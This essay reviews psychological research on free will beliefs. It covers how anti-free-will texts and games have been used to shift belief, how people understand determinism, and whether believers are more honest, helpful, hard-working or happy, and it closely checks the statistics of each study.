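### The texts and the thesis

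Vohs and Schooler wanted participants to believe that human behaviour is "under the control of predetermined forces", which sounds more like being forced to act than like determinism. Schooler and colleagues later pointed out that the texts in this research mix determinism with claims that people are predictable, that they are mere mechanisms, that conscious experience is irrelevant, and sometimes that fatalism is true.

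*Relating free will beliefs and attitudes* describes the Crick passage as teaching that conscious choices and reasons are only explanations people make up after unconscious brain activity. In *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory*, St Quinton (2024) used a version that includes the blunt sentence about predetermined choices shown in the first row below. Participants in *Automatic or controlled* read a paragraph about outside influences such as social pressure, then had to think about why ten statements in favour of free will were false.

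| What participants read or had to argue | Would a sceptic such as Pereboom agree? |
|---|---|
| "our choices have already been predetermined for us and we cannot change that" (Crick passage) | Only in part. If determinism is true, only one future is possible, but a person's own thinking helps bring it about |
| People's reasons are explanations they make up afterwards (Crick passage) | No. Reasons and deliberation influence what people do |
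| People are "collections of molecules that must obey the laws of physics" (Jerry Coyne's essay) | Quite possibly, but so could a compatibilist |
| People have no choice about whether they keep their resolutions (Coyne's essay) | Not if it means that resolving to do something makes no difference |
| It is false that people can overcome a dysfunctional environment (ten statements) | No. Some people do overcome it, though they owe their ability to do so to factors beyond their control |

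The exercise with the ten statements has a further problem. Participants picked two or three that had proved especially false in their own lives and described examples in detail. Someone who does this conscientiously will remember times when she gave in to temptation or failed to get over a bad start. If she then gives up early on a difficult task, those memories could be the reason. Another statement was that people can't blame their actions on anything but themselves, and anyone who explains why that is false is practising making excuses.

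Schooler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of denying free will from the effect of describing brain research. They wrote pairs of news articles about the same research, in which the scientists concluded either that free will is an illusion or that they had discovered how it works. The sceptical version lowered belief in free will in a pilot study, but later studies typically found no significant effect. Coyne's essay, which combines several challenges to free will, lowered belief more in an online study. The 223 participants each summarised one of three articles and rated the statement "I have free will" from 0 to 100. The average was 84 after the article in favour of free will, 74 after the sceptical news article and 63 after Coyne's essay.

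But the three groups did not differ significantly in their belief in determinism. Coyne's readers had apparently become less sure of free will without becoming more sure of determinism, which is supposed to rule it out. A hard incompatibilist could hold that combination of views.

### What people mean by free will

What a reader learns from "you have no free will" depends on what she thinks free will is. In *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung (2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants from countries including the United States, India, Turkey and Singapore. They concluded that people mainly understand free will as the ability to choose in line with their goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence that people's understanding also involves views about souls or determinism was inconclusive. Their conclusion applies best to educated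 Americans, the kind of people who took part in many of the experiments on cheating.

A reader who thinks free will means being able to choose what you want may take a text against free will as a claim that she is helpless, even if its author had only determinism in mind.

The review also bears on Saul Smilansky's case for illusionism, which starts from the claim that most people believe in libertarian free will. That claim has some support. When Schooler and colleagues surveyed 330 people, 79% agreed that free will is the ability to choose differently even if the past, the situation and one's own desires and beliefs were exactly the same. But people can accept this definition when they read it even if they didn't have it in mind before. Studies that ask about a particular person in a deterministic world often get different results.

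### Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah, where Vohs and Schooler also found participants, to imagine two universes. In Universe A, what happened before completely causes everything that happens, right back to the beginning. When John decides to have French fries for lunch, he couldn't have decided otherwise unless something earlier had been different. In Universe B, the past completely causes everything except human decisions, so when Mary decides to have French fries, she could have decided on something else. More than 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

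Nichols and Knobe asked one group whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. In that group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible. In a shorter version, in which Bill stabs his family, 50% said he could be fully morally responsible.

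The researchers assigned students to the questions at random. If 86% of such students would deny responsibility in the abstract and 72% would hold Bill responsible, then at least

86 + 72 − 100 = 58%

would do both and contradict themselves. The figure is rough, since each percentage comes from a sample, but it is hard to explain by dividing people into compatibilists and incompatibilists. Knobe (2026), in *Conflicting Intuitions*, also rejects the idea that the conflict is simply between people with different intuitions.

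Nichols and Knobe think that people hold an incompatibilist theory and apply it when they think calmly, but that their emotional reaction to Bill's crime overrides it. But milder crimes can also lead to compatibilist answers. In a scenario from an earlier study by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the world, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank. Jeremy robs it, and 83% of participants called him blameworthy. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* describes a similar result for an imaginary brain scanner that could predict every decision. Roughly four in five people said such a scanner would not rule out free will or responsibility.

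However, these stories are about prediction, and a perfect forecast may seem less threatening than a chain of causes. Some participants may also have kept assuming that Jeremy could have done otherwise, in which case they weren't judging a deterministic world.

### Bypassing

Nahmias and Dylan Murray think that many people who give the incompatibilist answer have misread determinism. In their experiments, people read descriptions of deterministic universes, including Universe A, and answered the usual questions about free will and responsibility. They also said whether they agreed that a person's decisions, wants and beliefs in that universe have no effect on what she does. Anyone who agrees has confused determinism with bypassing, because in Universe A John gets French fries as a result of wanting them and deciding to order them.

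Most participants who denied responsibility also made this mistake. Most of those who avoided it thought that people in a deterministic universe could be free and responsible. The wording of Universe A makes the mistake easy, because it ends with the statement that "it had to happen that John would decide to have French Fries". That is true only if everything before his decision was the same, and a reader who forgets this condition will take the statement as fatalism.

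An invented example shows how much the mistake could matter. Suppose 70 out of 100 people deny that anyone in Universe A is responsible. Of those 70, 60 mistakenly think decisions there have no effect, and so do 10 of the other 30. If we leave out everyone who made the mistake, 30 people remain, and only 10 of them deny responsibility. The share of apparent incompatibilists falls from 70% to 33%.

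Nahmias and Murray would say that the lower figure is closer to what people think. But the same numbers could arise in the opposite order. Someone may believe that a real decision has to be open, conclude that nobody in Universe A makes real decisions, and therefore agree that decisions have no effect there. We would then have excluded a sincere incompatibilist for a misunderstanding. A statistical analysis of the answers can show which order fits the data better, but it can't replace an experiment that changes one judgement and leaves the other alone.

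In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), Joshua Knobe defends the second interpretation. He discusses findings in which people deny that anyone in a deterministic universe could crave ice cream and then resist buying it. Knobe thinks people may mean what they say, and that their incompatibilism is so extreme that they see determinism as ruling out even ordinary self-control. Most researchers in the field would instead suspect that the question was badly designed.

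Who is right hardly matters for the experiments on cheating. A reader who accepts determinism and thinks it makes self-control impossible has a reason to stop trying to control herself, whether her view is a mistake or a sincere theory. Pereboom and Caruso would tell her that she can still resist the ice cream. The Crick passage makes things worse because it teaches readers to treat their reasons as stories made up afterwards, which is very close to bypassing.

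### What the questionnaires can miss

Researchers mostly measure belief in free will with one of two questionnaires. The FAD-Plus, which Paulhus and Carey published in 2011, has separate scales for free will, scientific determinism, fate and unpredictability. Azim Shariff and his colleagues used one of its items, "People have complete control over the decisions they make", in their survey on punishment. The Free Will Inventory, which Schooler and his colleagues developed with more than 1,500 participants, has five statements on each of free will, determinism and dualism, including "People always have free will".

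A compatibilist and a libertarian can both agree that people always have free will. Pereboom would disagree, and so might someone who has just lost her job and feels that nothing she does makes any difference. The score doesn't distinguish his view from her feeling, and none of the Inventory's five statements about free will is about what people deserve. The determinism scale doesn't solve the problem, because belief in free will and belief in determinism were uncorrelated when Schooler and his colleagues tested the Inventory. People evidently don't treat the two as opposites.

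The questionnaires can at least show how far readers are from real sceptics. St Quinton recruited 78 people who agreed with a description of incompatibilist scepticism. He compared them with 69 people who had read the anti-free-will Crick passage and 67 who had read the neutral one. On a seven-point scale, where a higher score means a stronger belief in free will, the averages were:

| Group | Belief in free will | Sense that life has meaning |
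|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1.09 | 4.23 |
| Readers of the anti-free-will passage | 4.39 | 3.33 |
| Readers of the neutral passage | 5.11 | 4.51 |

The average reader of the anti-free-will passage was still above the midpoint of 4. The passage had closed only

(5.11 − 4.39) / (5.11 − 1.09) = 18%

of the gap between ordinary people and sceptics. Yet its readers found life less meaningful than the sceptics did. If disbelief itself drained life of meaning, the sceptics should have scored lowest. One explanation is that sceptics know that choices and effort still matter, while people who have just read Crick have not had time to work that out. Another is that people who find scepticism bleak don't stay sceptics for long. St Quinton's comparison can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the sceptics to their view.

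*Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency* compared the FAD-Plus answers of 51 people in two sessions, one with an anti-free-will text and one without. On average, the text shifted them slightly towards determinism (d = 0.21), but eleven reported a stronger belief in free will after reading it. Chance variation could explain some of these increases, and other people may have been reacting against the text.

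### A day and a week later

In a January 2026 paper, *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, Oliver Genschow, John Protzko and Senne Braem tested whether the change in belief lasts. The paper was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. In the first two experiments, people who had read a short anti-free-will text reported weaker beliefs related to free will than a control group, both that day and the next. In the second, the difference was still there after a week.

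A week is a surprisingly long time for one short text to affect a belief people have held since childhood. In the third experiment, the researchers made sure participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the reading session, and the effect no longer lasted.

The most natural explanation is a demand effect, since participants in the first two experiments could recognise the topic and remember the text. They might also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. Alternatively, the questionnaire may have reminded them of an argument they had found convincing, and they really did doubt free will whenever they thought of it. That would be a real shift in belief, but it would be unlikely to affect behaviour, because people aren't usually reminded of Crick's argument when they have to decide, for example, whether to return extra change.

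Both explanations cast doubt on earlier manipulation checks. Researchers usually gave participants the questionnaire in the same session as the text, when the connection was easiest to notice. The average drop in Genschow and colleagues' meta-analysis may therefore overstate how much belief changed. The immediate change could still be real despite the third experiment, because belief could fall for an hour and recover overnight. Schooler and his colleagues had also found that the Crick passage changed beliefs more when participants thought the reading and the later tasks belonged to separate studies, which is some evidence against a pure demand effect.

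If the checks did mostly record demand effects, neither the null results nor Vohs and Schooler's positive ones tell us much about disbelief.

### Learning by losing control

*Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (2023) tried to avoid demand effects by leaving out the arguments. In two preregistered studies, 599 people played couriers in a video game, driving a car along forked roads and picking up a package at each fork. Some could choose either road. Others could steer, but invisible walls forced them down one road. A third group's car followed a fixed path whichever keys they pressed.

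In the first study, players answered the Free Will Inventory about the inhabitants of Erta. Those who had lost some or all of their control believed less in the Ertans' free will, but they did not believe more in determinism on Erta. In the second study, 450 people played the same game and answered the usual questions about human beings. They felt less control and less responsibility during the restricted games, but their general belief in free will did not change. The data were about 38 times as likely if the game had no effect on that belief as if it had one.

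The researchers suspect that earlier manipulation checks succeeded largely because of demand effects. Their results are consistent with that but are weak evidence for it, because losing control of a cartoon car gives players no reason to change their minds about people. The game also had the same fault as the texts, bypassing, in a purer form. When the car doesn't respond to the keys, the player's decisions have no effect on where it goes, whereas a sceptic would say that people's decisions do affect what happens in their lives.

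In *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale, August 2026), a researcher describes two experiments run with Brock Bastian. In one, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone, and in the other, 262 wrote about a time someone had hurt them. Those who then read arguments against free will were more forgiving than those who read material in favour of it, but they still agreed that the person who did the harm was responsible and at fault.

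These readers had not concluded that nothing anyone does matters, so perhaps they understood scepticism better than most. Or they may have hardly taken it in. Someone who says "it was my fault" may mean that she owes the other person an explanation, which Pereboom accepts, or that she deserves to suffer, which he denies.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test needs people who understand scepticism, accept it and have lived with it for a while. Researchers could offer a term-long course on scepticism to a random half of a large group of volunteers, and an equally demanding philosophy course on another subject to the rest. They could check understanding by asking whether deliberation affects what people do (it does), whether things would turn out the same whatever anyone wanted (they wouldn't), and whether a wrongdoer can deserve to suffer even if the suffering does no good (sceptics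 say she can't). A third group could study a text that teaches bypassing, which would show how much of any harm comes from mistaking scepticism for bypassing.

Acceptance is harder, because nobody can assign it. The students who end up convinced may differ from the others in many ways, so the researchers would have to compare everyone offered the course on scepticism with everyone offered the other one. This makes any effect look smaller. Suppose the course convinces one student in five, and becoming convinced makes those students less honest by half a standard deviation. The difference between the whole groups is then

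0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

and the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The researchers would also need to observe each student several times over a long period, because the first effects may not last. A student who has just given up a belief she took for granted may feel lost for a month and then recover, as the optimists predict, or behave well out of habit for a year and then slip, as Smilansky might fear. They would need to observe her in situations that don't remind her of the course, such as when a waiter gives her too much change.

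Nobody seems to have run such a study. The ten-week neuroscience class that Shariff and his colleagues followed lasted long enough, but it taught brain science rather than scepticism, and its students were not a random sample. St Quinton's sceptics are a closer match in their beliefs, but they became sceptics on their own. Researchers have begun to ask how such people come to their view, as in *What Influences Free Will Skeptics to be Skeptics?* (2026).

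## Are believers in free will more honest, helpful, hard-working or happy?

Without such a study, the easiest way to learn about lasting beliefs is to ask people what they already think about free will and see how they behave. Nobody has to persuade them, and their beliefs are probably years old. But believers and disbelievers may differ in many other ways, because their beliefs weren't assigned at random.

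If believers in free will turn out to be kinder, their belief may not be the reason. Many churches teach that people have free will and souls and should help the poor, so a churchgoer may believe in free will and volunteer at a food bank without the belief causing the volunteering. Statisticians call religion a confounder in this case, and the sense of personal control is another. Someone with money, good health and an interesting job has more control over her life than most people, which may make her both happier and readier to agree that people choose freely. Success can also cause the belief, as when a promotion persuades someone that people can achieve whatever they want.

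Researchers deal with confounders by comparing people who are equally religious, or who feel equally in control. This works only for the confounders they thought of and measured well.

Psychologists have sometimes treated these correlations as proof of cause and effect. Baumeister and Brewer (2012), in *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, list "actual quality of performance on the job" among the things that disbelief has been shown to reduce. They were presumably referring to a 2010 study that Baumeister co-wrote, which measured workers' beliefs without trying to change them.

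### Giving money and reporting dice rolls

In *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, Crone and Levy (2018) set out to explain why believers in free will behave better, but their four online studies of 921 Americans found that believers did not behave better. Neil Levy is himself a free will sceptic, but he and Crone had not expected this null result.

In the first study, 210 people could give some or all of a ten-cent bonus to the American Red Cross, and 48% gave nothing. In the other three, 711 people repeatedly chose how to divide money between themselves and a charity. They also rolled a die in private, learned which numbers paid the most, and reported what they had rolled. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but if disbelievers lied more, they would report high-paying numbers more often. In one of these three studies, everyone received between one and six cents.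 In the other two, the prizes ranged from $5 to $30, but only one participant, picked at random, was paid.

A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two things don't go together at all. Crone and Levy pooled their studies and found these correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Generosity | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will (FAD-Plus) | −.06 (−.12 to .01) | −.03 (−.11 to .04) |
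| Belief in free will (Free Will Inventory) | −.05 (−.12 to .02) | −.05 (−.18 to .07) |
| Belief in dualism | .03 (−.04 to .10) | −.13 (−.21 to −.04) |
| Moral identity | .17 (.11 to .24) | −.16 (−.23 to −.08) |

Moral identity is how much being caring and fair matters to someone's view of herself. It predicted both kinds of behaviour, so the tasks evidently measured something real.

The result for generosity is strong. Baumeister and his colleagues had reported a link of about .30 between belief and helpfulness in 2009, and the intervals here exclude anything close to that. The result for cheating is weaker because a single die roll is a noisy measure. Suppose one person in five lies and always claims the top prize. Since honest people also roll high numbers, lying would correlate only about .55 with the reported roll. If disbelief and lying were themselves correlated at .20, the correlation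 between belief and the reported roll would be

−.20 × .55 = −.11,

which is just inside the first interval. A modest link between disbelief and cheating is therefore still possible.

Crone and Levy also point out that people who can't be caught don't need an excuse. If disbelief in free will leads people to cheat by giving them an excuse, the effect might appear only when they expect to justify themselves to somebody. But this wouldn't explain the result of Vohs and Schooler's coin experiment, because the students who paid themselves couldn't be caught either.

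The link between dualism and honesty needs similar caution, because Crone and Levy ran 14 tests, pairing each of seven beliefs with two kinds of behaviour. If no belief were related to either behaviour and the tests were independent, there would be about a 7% chance that at least one would reach p < .005, as this one did.

### Disapproving of cheating

In *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (2017), Martin, Rigoni and Vohs analyzed answers that 65,111 people in 46 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 2005 and 2009. People with a stronger belief in free will disapproved more of cheating on taxes, claiming benefits without being entitled to them, avoiding fares and taking bribes. They were also more likely to say that severe punishment of criminals is essential to democracy.

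The differences were small. Two people who were two standard deviations apart in their belief in free will differed on average by 0.09 points in disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 10, and by 0.26 points in support for punishment. The link with disapproval was missing in countries with corrupt and unaccountable governments. Martin and colleagues suggest that people there blame dishonesty on circumstances or see it as a sensible strategy, and so infer little from it about a person's character.

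The survey had no proper questionnaire on free will, so Martin and colleagues averaged the answers to two questions. One asked whether fate determines everything in life or people shape their own fate, and the other asked how much freedom of choice and control respondents had over their lives. When they analysed the answers separately, only the second predicted disapproval across all the countries. The link may therefore be between disapproval and a sense of personal control, which is one of the possible confounders.

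The link between belief in free will and punishment held for both questions and in all kinds of countries. It also fits the survey of 244 Americans by Azim Shariff and his colleagues. But some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would make the link with punishment appear stronger. It would also make the link with disapproval of cheating appear weaker, because a high number on that question meant that cheating was justifiable.

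Martin and colleagues write that their findings "confirm causal conclusions from experimental research", though they concede that attitudes to wrongdoing might instead shape beliefs about free will. Nobody observed any dishonest conduct in their study, so the data can't confirm conclusions about it. Many of the Brno customers who kept the money would probably have told a survey that taking what isn't yours is wrong. Crone and Levy did observe conduct, though in far fewer people and only one country, and found no link with belief in free will.

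### Helping, and belief in the soul

Baumeister's 2009 finding that believers in free will are more willing to help came from only 52 people. Genschow (2023), in *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, tested it again with 1,467 people in five studies and also measured belief in dualism.

| Study | People | Measure of helping | Correlation with belief in free will | Correlation with belief in dualism |
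|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 355 in Germany | Likelihood of helping in ten imagined situations | .13 | .26 |
| 2 | 359 in Germany | Hours offered to a researcher who needed volunteers | .07 | .12 |
| 3 | 253 on Mechanical Turk | Hours offered to an imaginary orphaned student raising her siblings | .09 | .22 |
| 4 | 251 on Mechanical Turk | The same | .01 | .04 |
| 5 | 249 on Mechanical Turk | How often they said they had helped strangers and neighbours | .39 | .58 |

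Across all the studies combined, the correlation was .14 for belief in free will and .26 for belief in dualism. FORRT counts this as a successful replication of Baumeister's result, which is generous because the correlation with belief in free will was significant only in the first and last studies. It was not significant in the third, which used Baumeister's own story about the student.

The first study shows how dualism changes the picture. People who believed in free will also tended to believe in dualism (r = .29), so part of the link between free will and helping could simply come from dualism. To estimate what is left when people have the same belief in dualism, one subtracts the indirect part and rescales:

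(.13 − .26 × .29) / (1 − .29²) = .06.

The original link shrank by more than half. In Genschow's fuller analysis, which also controlled for mood and belief in determinism, the remaining link was .05, too small to distinguish from zero.

This undermines the original interpretation, that believing in free will makes people helpful. If belief in souls is what makes them helpful, the worry about free will scepticism is misdirected. Most compatibilists think a purely physical person could have free will, and a compatibilist who doesn't believe in souls would be as much of a concern as a free will sceptic like Derk Pereboom. The finding also affects how to interpret the experiments, because anti-free-will texts lower belief in dualism about as much as belief in free will.

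But dualism may not cause helping either. Genschow suggests that people might help others for the good of their immortal souls. A simpler explanation is that religious people learn both to believe in souls and to help. Genschow tested this explanation only in the fourth study, where dualism was barely a significant predictor of helping after he controlled for religiosity and seven other measures (p = .050), and hardly correlated with helping on its own. When Crone and Levy's participants gave away real money, dualism made no difference.

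The fifth study raises a different problem. People who agreed most strongly with determinism also said they had helped the most (r = .61), a stronger correlation than for dualism. It is more likely that some participants chose high numbers throughout than that determinists are unusually kind. The questionnaire couldn't reveal this, because agreeing with a statement never indicated less belief. Genschow acknowledges the problem, but replies that it doesn't explain why dualism still predicted helping after he controlled for the other beliefs. Without the fifth study, a simple weighted average of the correlations falls to about .08 for free will and .17 for dualism.

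### Work and study

The best-known evidence on effort comes from Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues (2010), in *Personal Philosophy and Personnel Achievement*. They first asked 143 students how well they expected to do in their careers, using statements such as "Whoever hires me will regret it". Students with a stronger belief in free will expected to do better (r = .33), even after the researchers controlled for personality, exam scores and locus of control (the sense of control over one's life).

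The second study used supervisors' ratings to measure how well people worked, rather than how much success they expected. At an agency for day labourers, 65 workers filled in questionnaires, and a supervisor rated their effort, reliability, attendance, influence on other workers and general performance. Workers who believed more strongly in free will got better ratings overall (r = .30, p = .014).

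This is better evidence than a questionnaire about intentions, because the workers were rated by their supervisors. But the estimate is imprecise. With 65 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .06 to .51. The researchers measured the workers' energy, satisfaction with life and belief in the value of hard work, but they measured conscientiousness and locus of control only in the students. They therefore can't show that belief in free will predicts a supervisor's rating better than a general sense of control does.

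The questionnaire Stillman and colleagues used included the statement "People can overcome any obstacles if they truly want to". An energetic and confident worker is likely to agree with that, whether or not she thinks people deserve praise or blame. Stillman and colleagues also explain their prediction partly by saying that ordinary people connect determinism with fatalism. If they are right, the study is about the effects of feeling that effort is useless, and free will sceptics don't believe that it is.

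In the first study in *The Freedom to Excel* (Feldman, Chandrashekar and Wong, 2016), 116 students in Hong Kong answered the question "Do you have free will?" on a scale from 0 to 100 and then searched 16 English sentences for spelling mistakes. Those who believed more strongly in free will found slightly more mistakes (r = .20, 95% confidence interval about .02 to .37) and took less time over each. The link with time was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender and country of origin (p = .077).

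The second study, which is more informative, measured how strongly 614 students believed in free will at the start of a semester and compared this with their grades at the end. Stronger belief predicted better grades, even after Feldman and colleagues accounted for self-control and for whether students thought that qualities such as intelligence can change. With so many students, though, a correlation of only .08 would be statistically significant, so a significant result could still be small.

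The students stated their beliefs before they got their end-of-semester grades, so those grades can't have caused the beliefs, but earlier grades could have. A student who has done well at school for ten years has good reason to think that her choices determine her results, and she will probably do well again. The British Psychological Society digest made a similar point about the study, that abler or more advantaged students may be more likely to believe in their own free will.

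Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either study. *Agency beliefs over time and across cultures* (2018) extends the work to job satisfaction, which is different from job performance. It concludes that in the United States and Taiwan, belief in free will predicts job satisfaction over time better than related beliefs alone do.

### Good moods and good memories

The newest large study is about happiness. *Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (Diel, van der Spiegel and colleagues, June 2026) reports two studies of everyday mood and an experiment.

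In the first study, 429 people in Germany answered a questionnaire about free will, and then a phone app asked them five times a day for six days whether they felt good or bad. They sent 9,229 reports, of which 79% were "good". After the researchers had controlled for religion, self-control, life satisfaction and several other things, each extra point of belief on a seven-point scale raised the odds of a good report by 15%. That sounds like more than it is. Odds are the number of good reports for each bad one, here 3.68, and

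3.68 × 1.15 = 4.23,

which corresponds to about 81% good reports instead of 79%.

The second study followed 952 people in England, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland during the 2024 European football championship. The day after each of their national team's matches, they said how happy they were. Stronger believers in free will were again happier, and differences in life satisfaction didn't explain the gap.

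Neither study measured how much control people felt they had over their own lives. When other psychologists did, personal control predicted life satisfaction and stress even after they accounted for belief in free will. In their second study, day-to-day changes in belief in free will did not significantly predict stress or depression once they accounted for personal control. A happy person who feels in control of her life may therefore believe in free will without that belief improving her mood.

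An experiment could settle this, and Diel and colleagues ran one with 1,053 people. Half read a short text supporting free will and half a text denying it, and both groups imagined that the text was true. They then chose three of six statements to imagine applying to their own lives. One was about being able to override the influence of one's genes and environment or, in the other group, being unable to. For each statement they described an experience of their own, and then answered the question "How did you feel after this experience?" The averages were 5.20 and 3.25 on a seven-point scale, so

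d = (5.20 − 3.25) / 1.10 = 1.77.

This is one of the largest effects in the literature, but it probably has little to do with belief. The experiment mostly shows that people felt better after their successes than after their failures. Someone looking for an example of overriding her genes and environment may remember the day she quit smoking, while someone looking for an example of being unable to may remember the day she started again. Both report how they felt at the time. A text read in 2026 can't have made someone miserable in 2019, although it may affect how she remembers feeling.

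Nor did the researchers check whether anyone's belief had changed. Their manipulation check asked whether, *based on the text*, free will is an illusion, which a convinced libertarian could answer correctly after reading the text against it. Even in the pooled experiments, the strongest method, a text combined with statements, separated the two groups' beliefs by only 0.79 standard deviations. If belief explained Diel's result, mood would have to change by

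1.77 / 0.79 = 2.2

standard deviations for each standard deviation of belief. The first study gives no hint of anything so powerful.

A better experiment would separate the effect of the texts from that of the memories. Some people who read the text against free will could describe good things they owe to their genes or upbringing, such as a talent for music or a grandmother who taught them to be patient. Some who read the text in favour could describe free choices they regret. Everyone would then say how they feel. If the readers of the text against free will felt worse whichever memories they described, the text would be a plausible cause.

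Diel and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that encouraging a free-will perspective makes people feel better, and so does Kara-Yakoubian (2026) in *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost. The same doubt applies to some earlier work, because Diel and colleagues adapted an exercise that Seto and a colleague introduced in 2016, which uses ten statements about free will. In the earlier work, people who described how the statements had proved false in their own lives later felt less in touch with their true selves and less able to rise in society, but the memories alone could produce both feelings.

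### People who have lived with scepticism

All these studies compare people who believe strongly in free will with people who believe in it less. Few people in the second group are sceptics in Pereboom's sense. St Quinton is one of the few researchers to have looked for real sceptics. Besides the comparison with readers of the Crick passage, he ran two studies in which participants weren't given a text to read, one with people from social media and free will forums and one with people from Mechanical Turk. He found no significant difference between sceptics and others in how satisfying or meaningful they considered their lives.

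| Comparison | Satisfaction: sceptics | Satisfaction: others | Meaning: sceptics | Meaning: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forums and social media (105 sceptics, 115 others) | 3.98 | 4.37 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Mechanical Turk (87 sceptics, 99 others) | 3.68 | 3.93 | 3.80 | 4.06 |
| Sceptics and readers of the neutral passage (78 and 67) | 4.02 | 4.52 | 4.23 | 4.51 |

The sceptics scored lower in all six comparisons. Each study was too small to detect a modest difference, but pooling them as in a meta-analysis gives d = 0.22 for satisfaction (95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.39) and d = 0.17 for meaning (0.01 to 0.34). St Quinton is right that sceptics can live satisfying lives, since their averages were close to everyone else's, but his data don't support the stronger claim that they are just as satisfied. The data also don't show that scepticism made anyone less happy, because people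 who are already dissatisfied may be more drawn to it.

St Quinton didn't ask how long the sceptics had held their view. Their average age was about 26, so few can have held it for decades. He mentions a 2024 qualitative study by Tegtmeier in which sceptics didn't think their view made life less meaningful, though people aren't always good judges of how a belief has affected them.

There is hardly any evidence on people who have been sceptics for years, and apparently none on whether they cheat more, help less or work less hard. Some of it would be easy to collect. Crone and Levy's die task takes a few minutes, and about 390 sceptics and 390 believers would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the rolls they report. St Quinton found 270 sceptics for his three studies. But to learn whether scepticism had changed people, researchers would also need to know what the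 sceptics were like before they stopped believing in free will.
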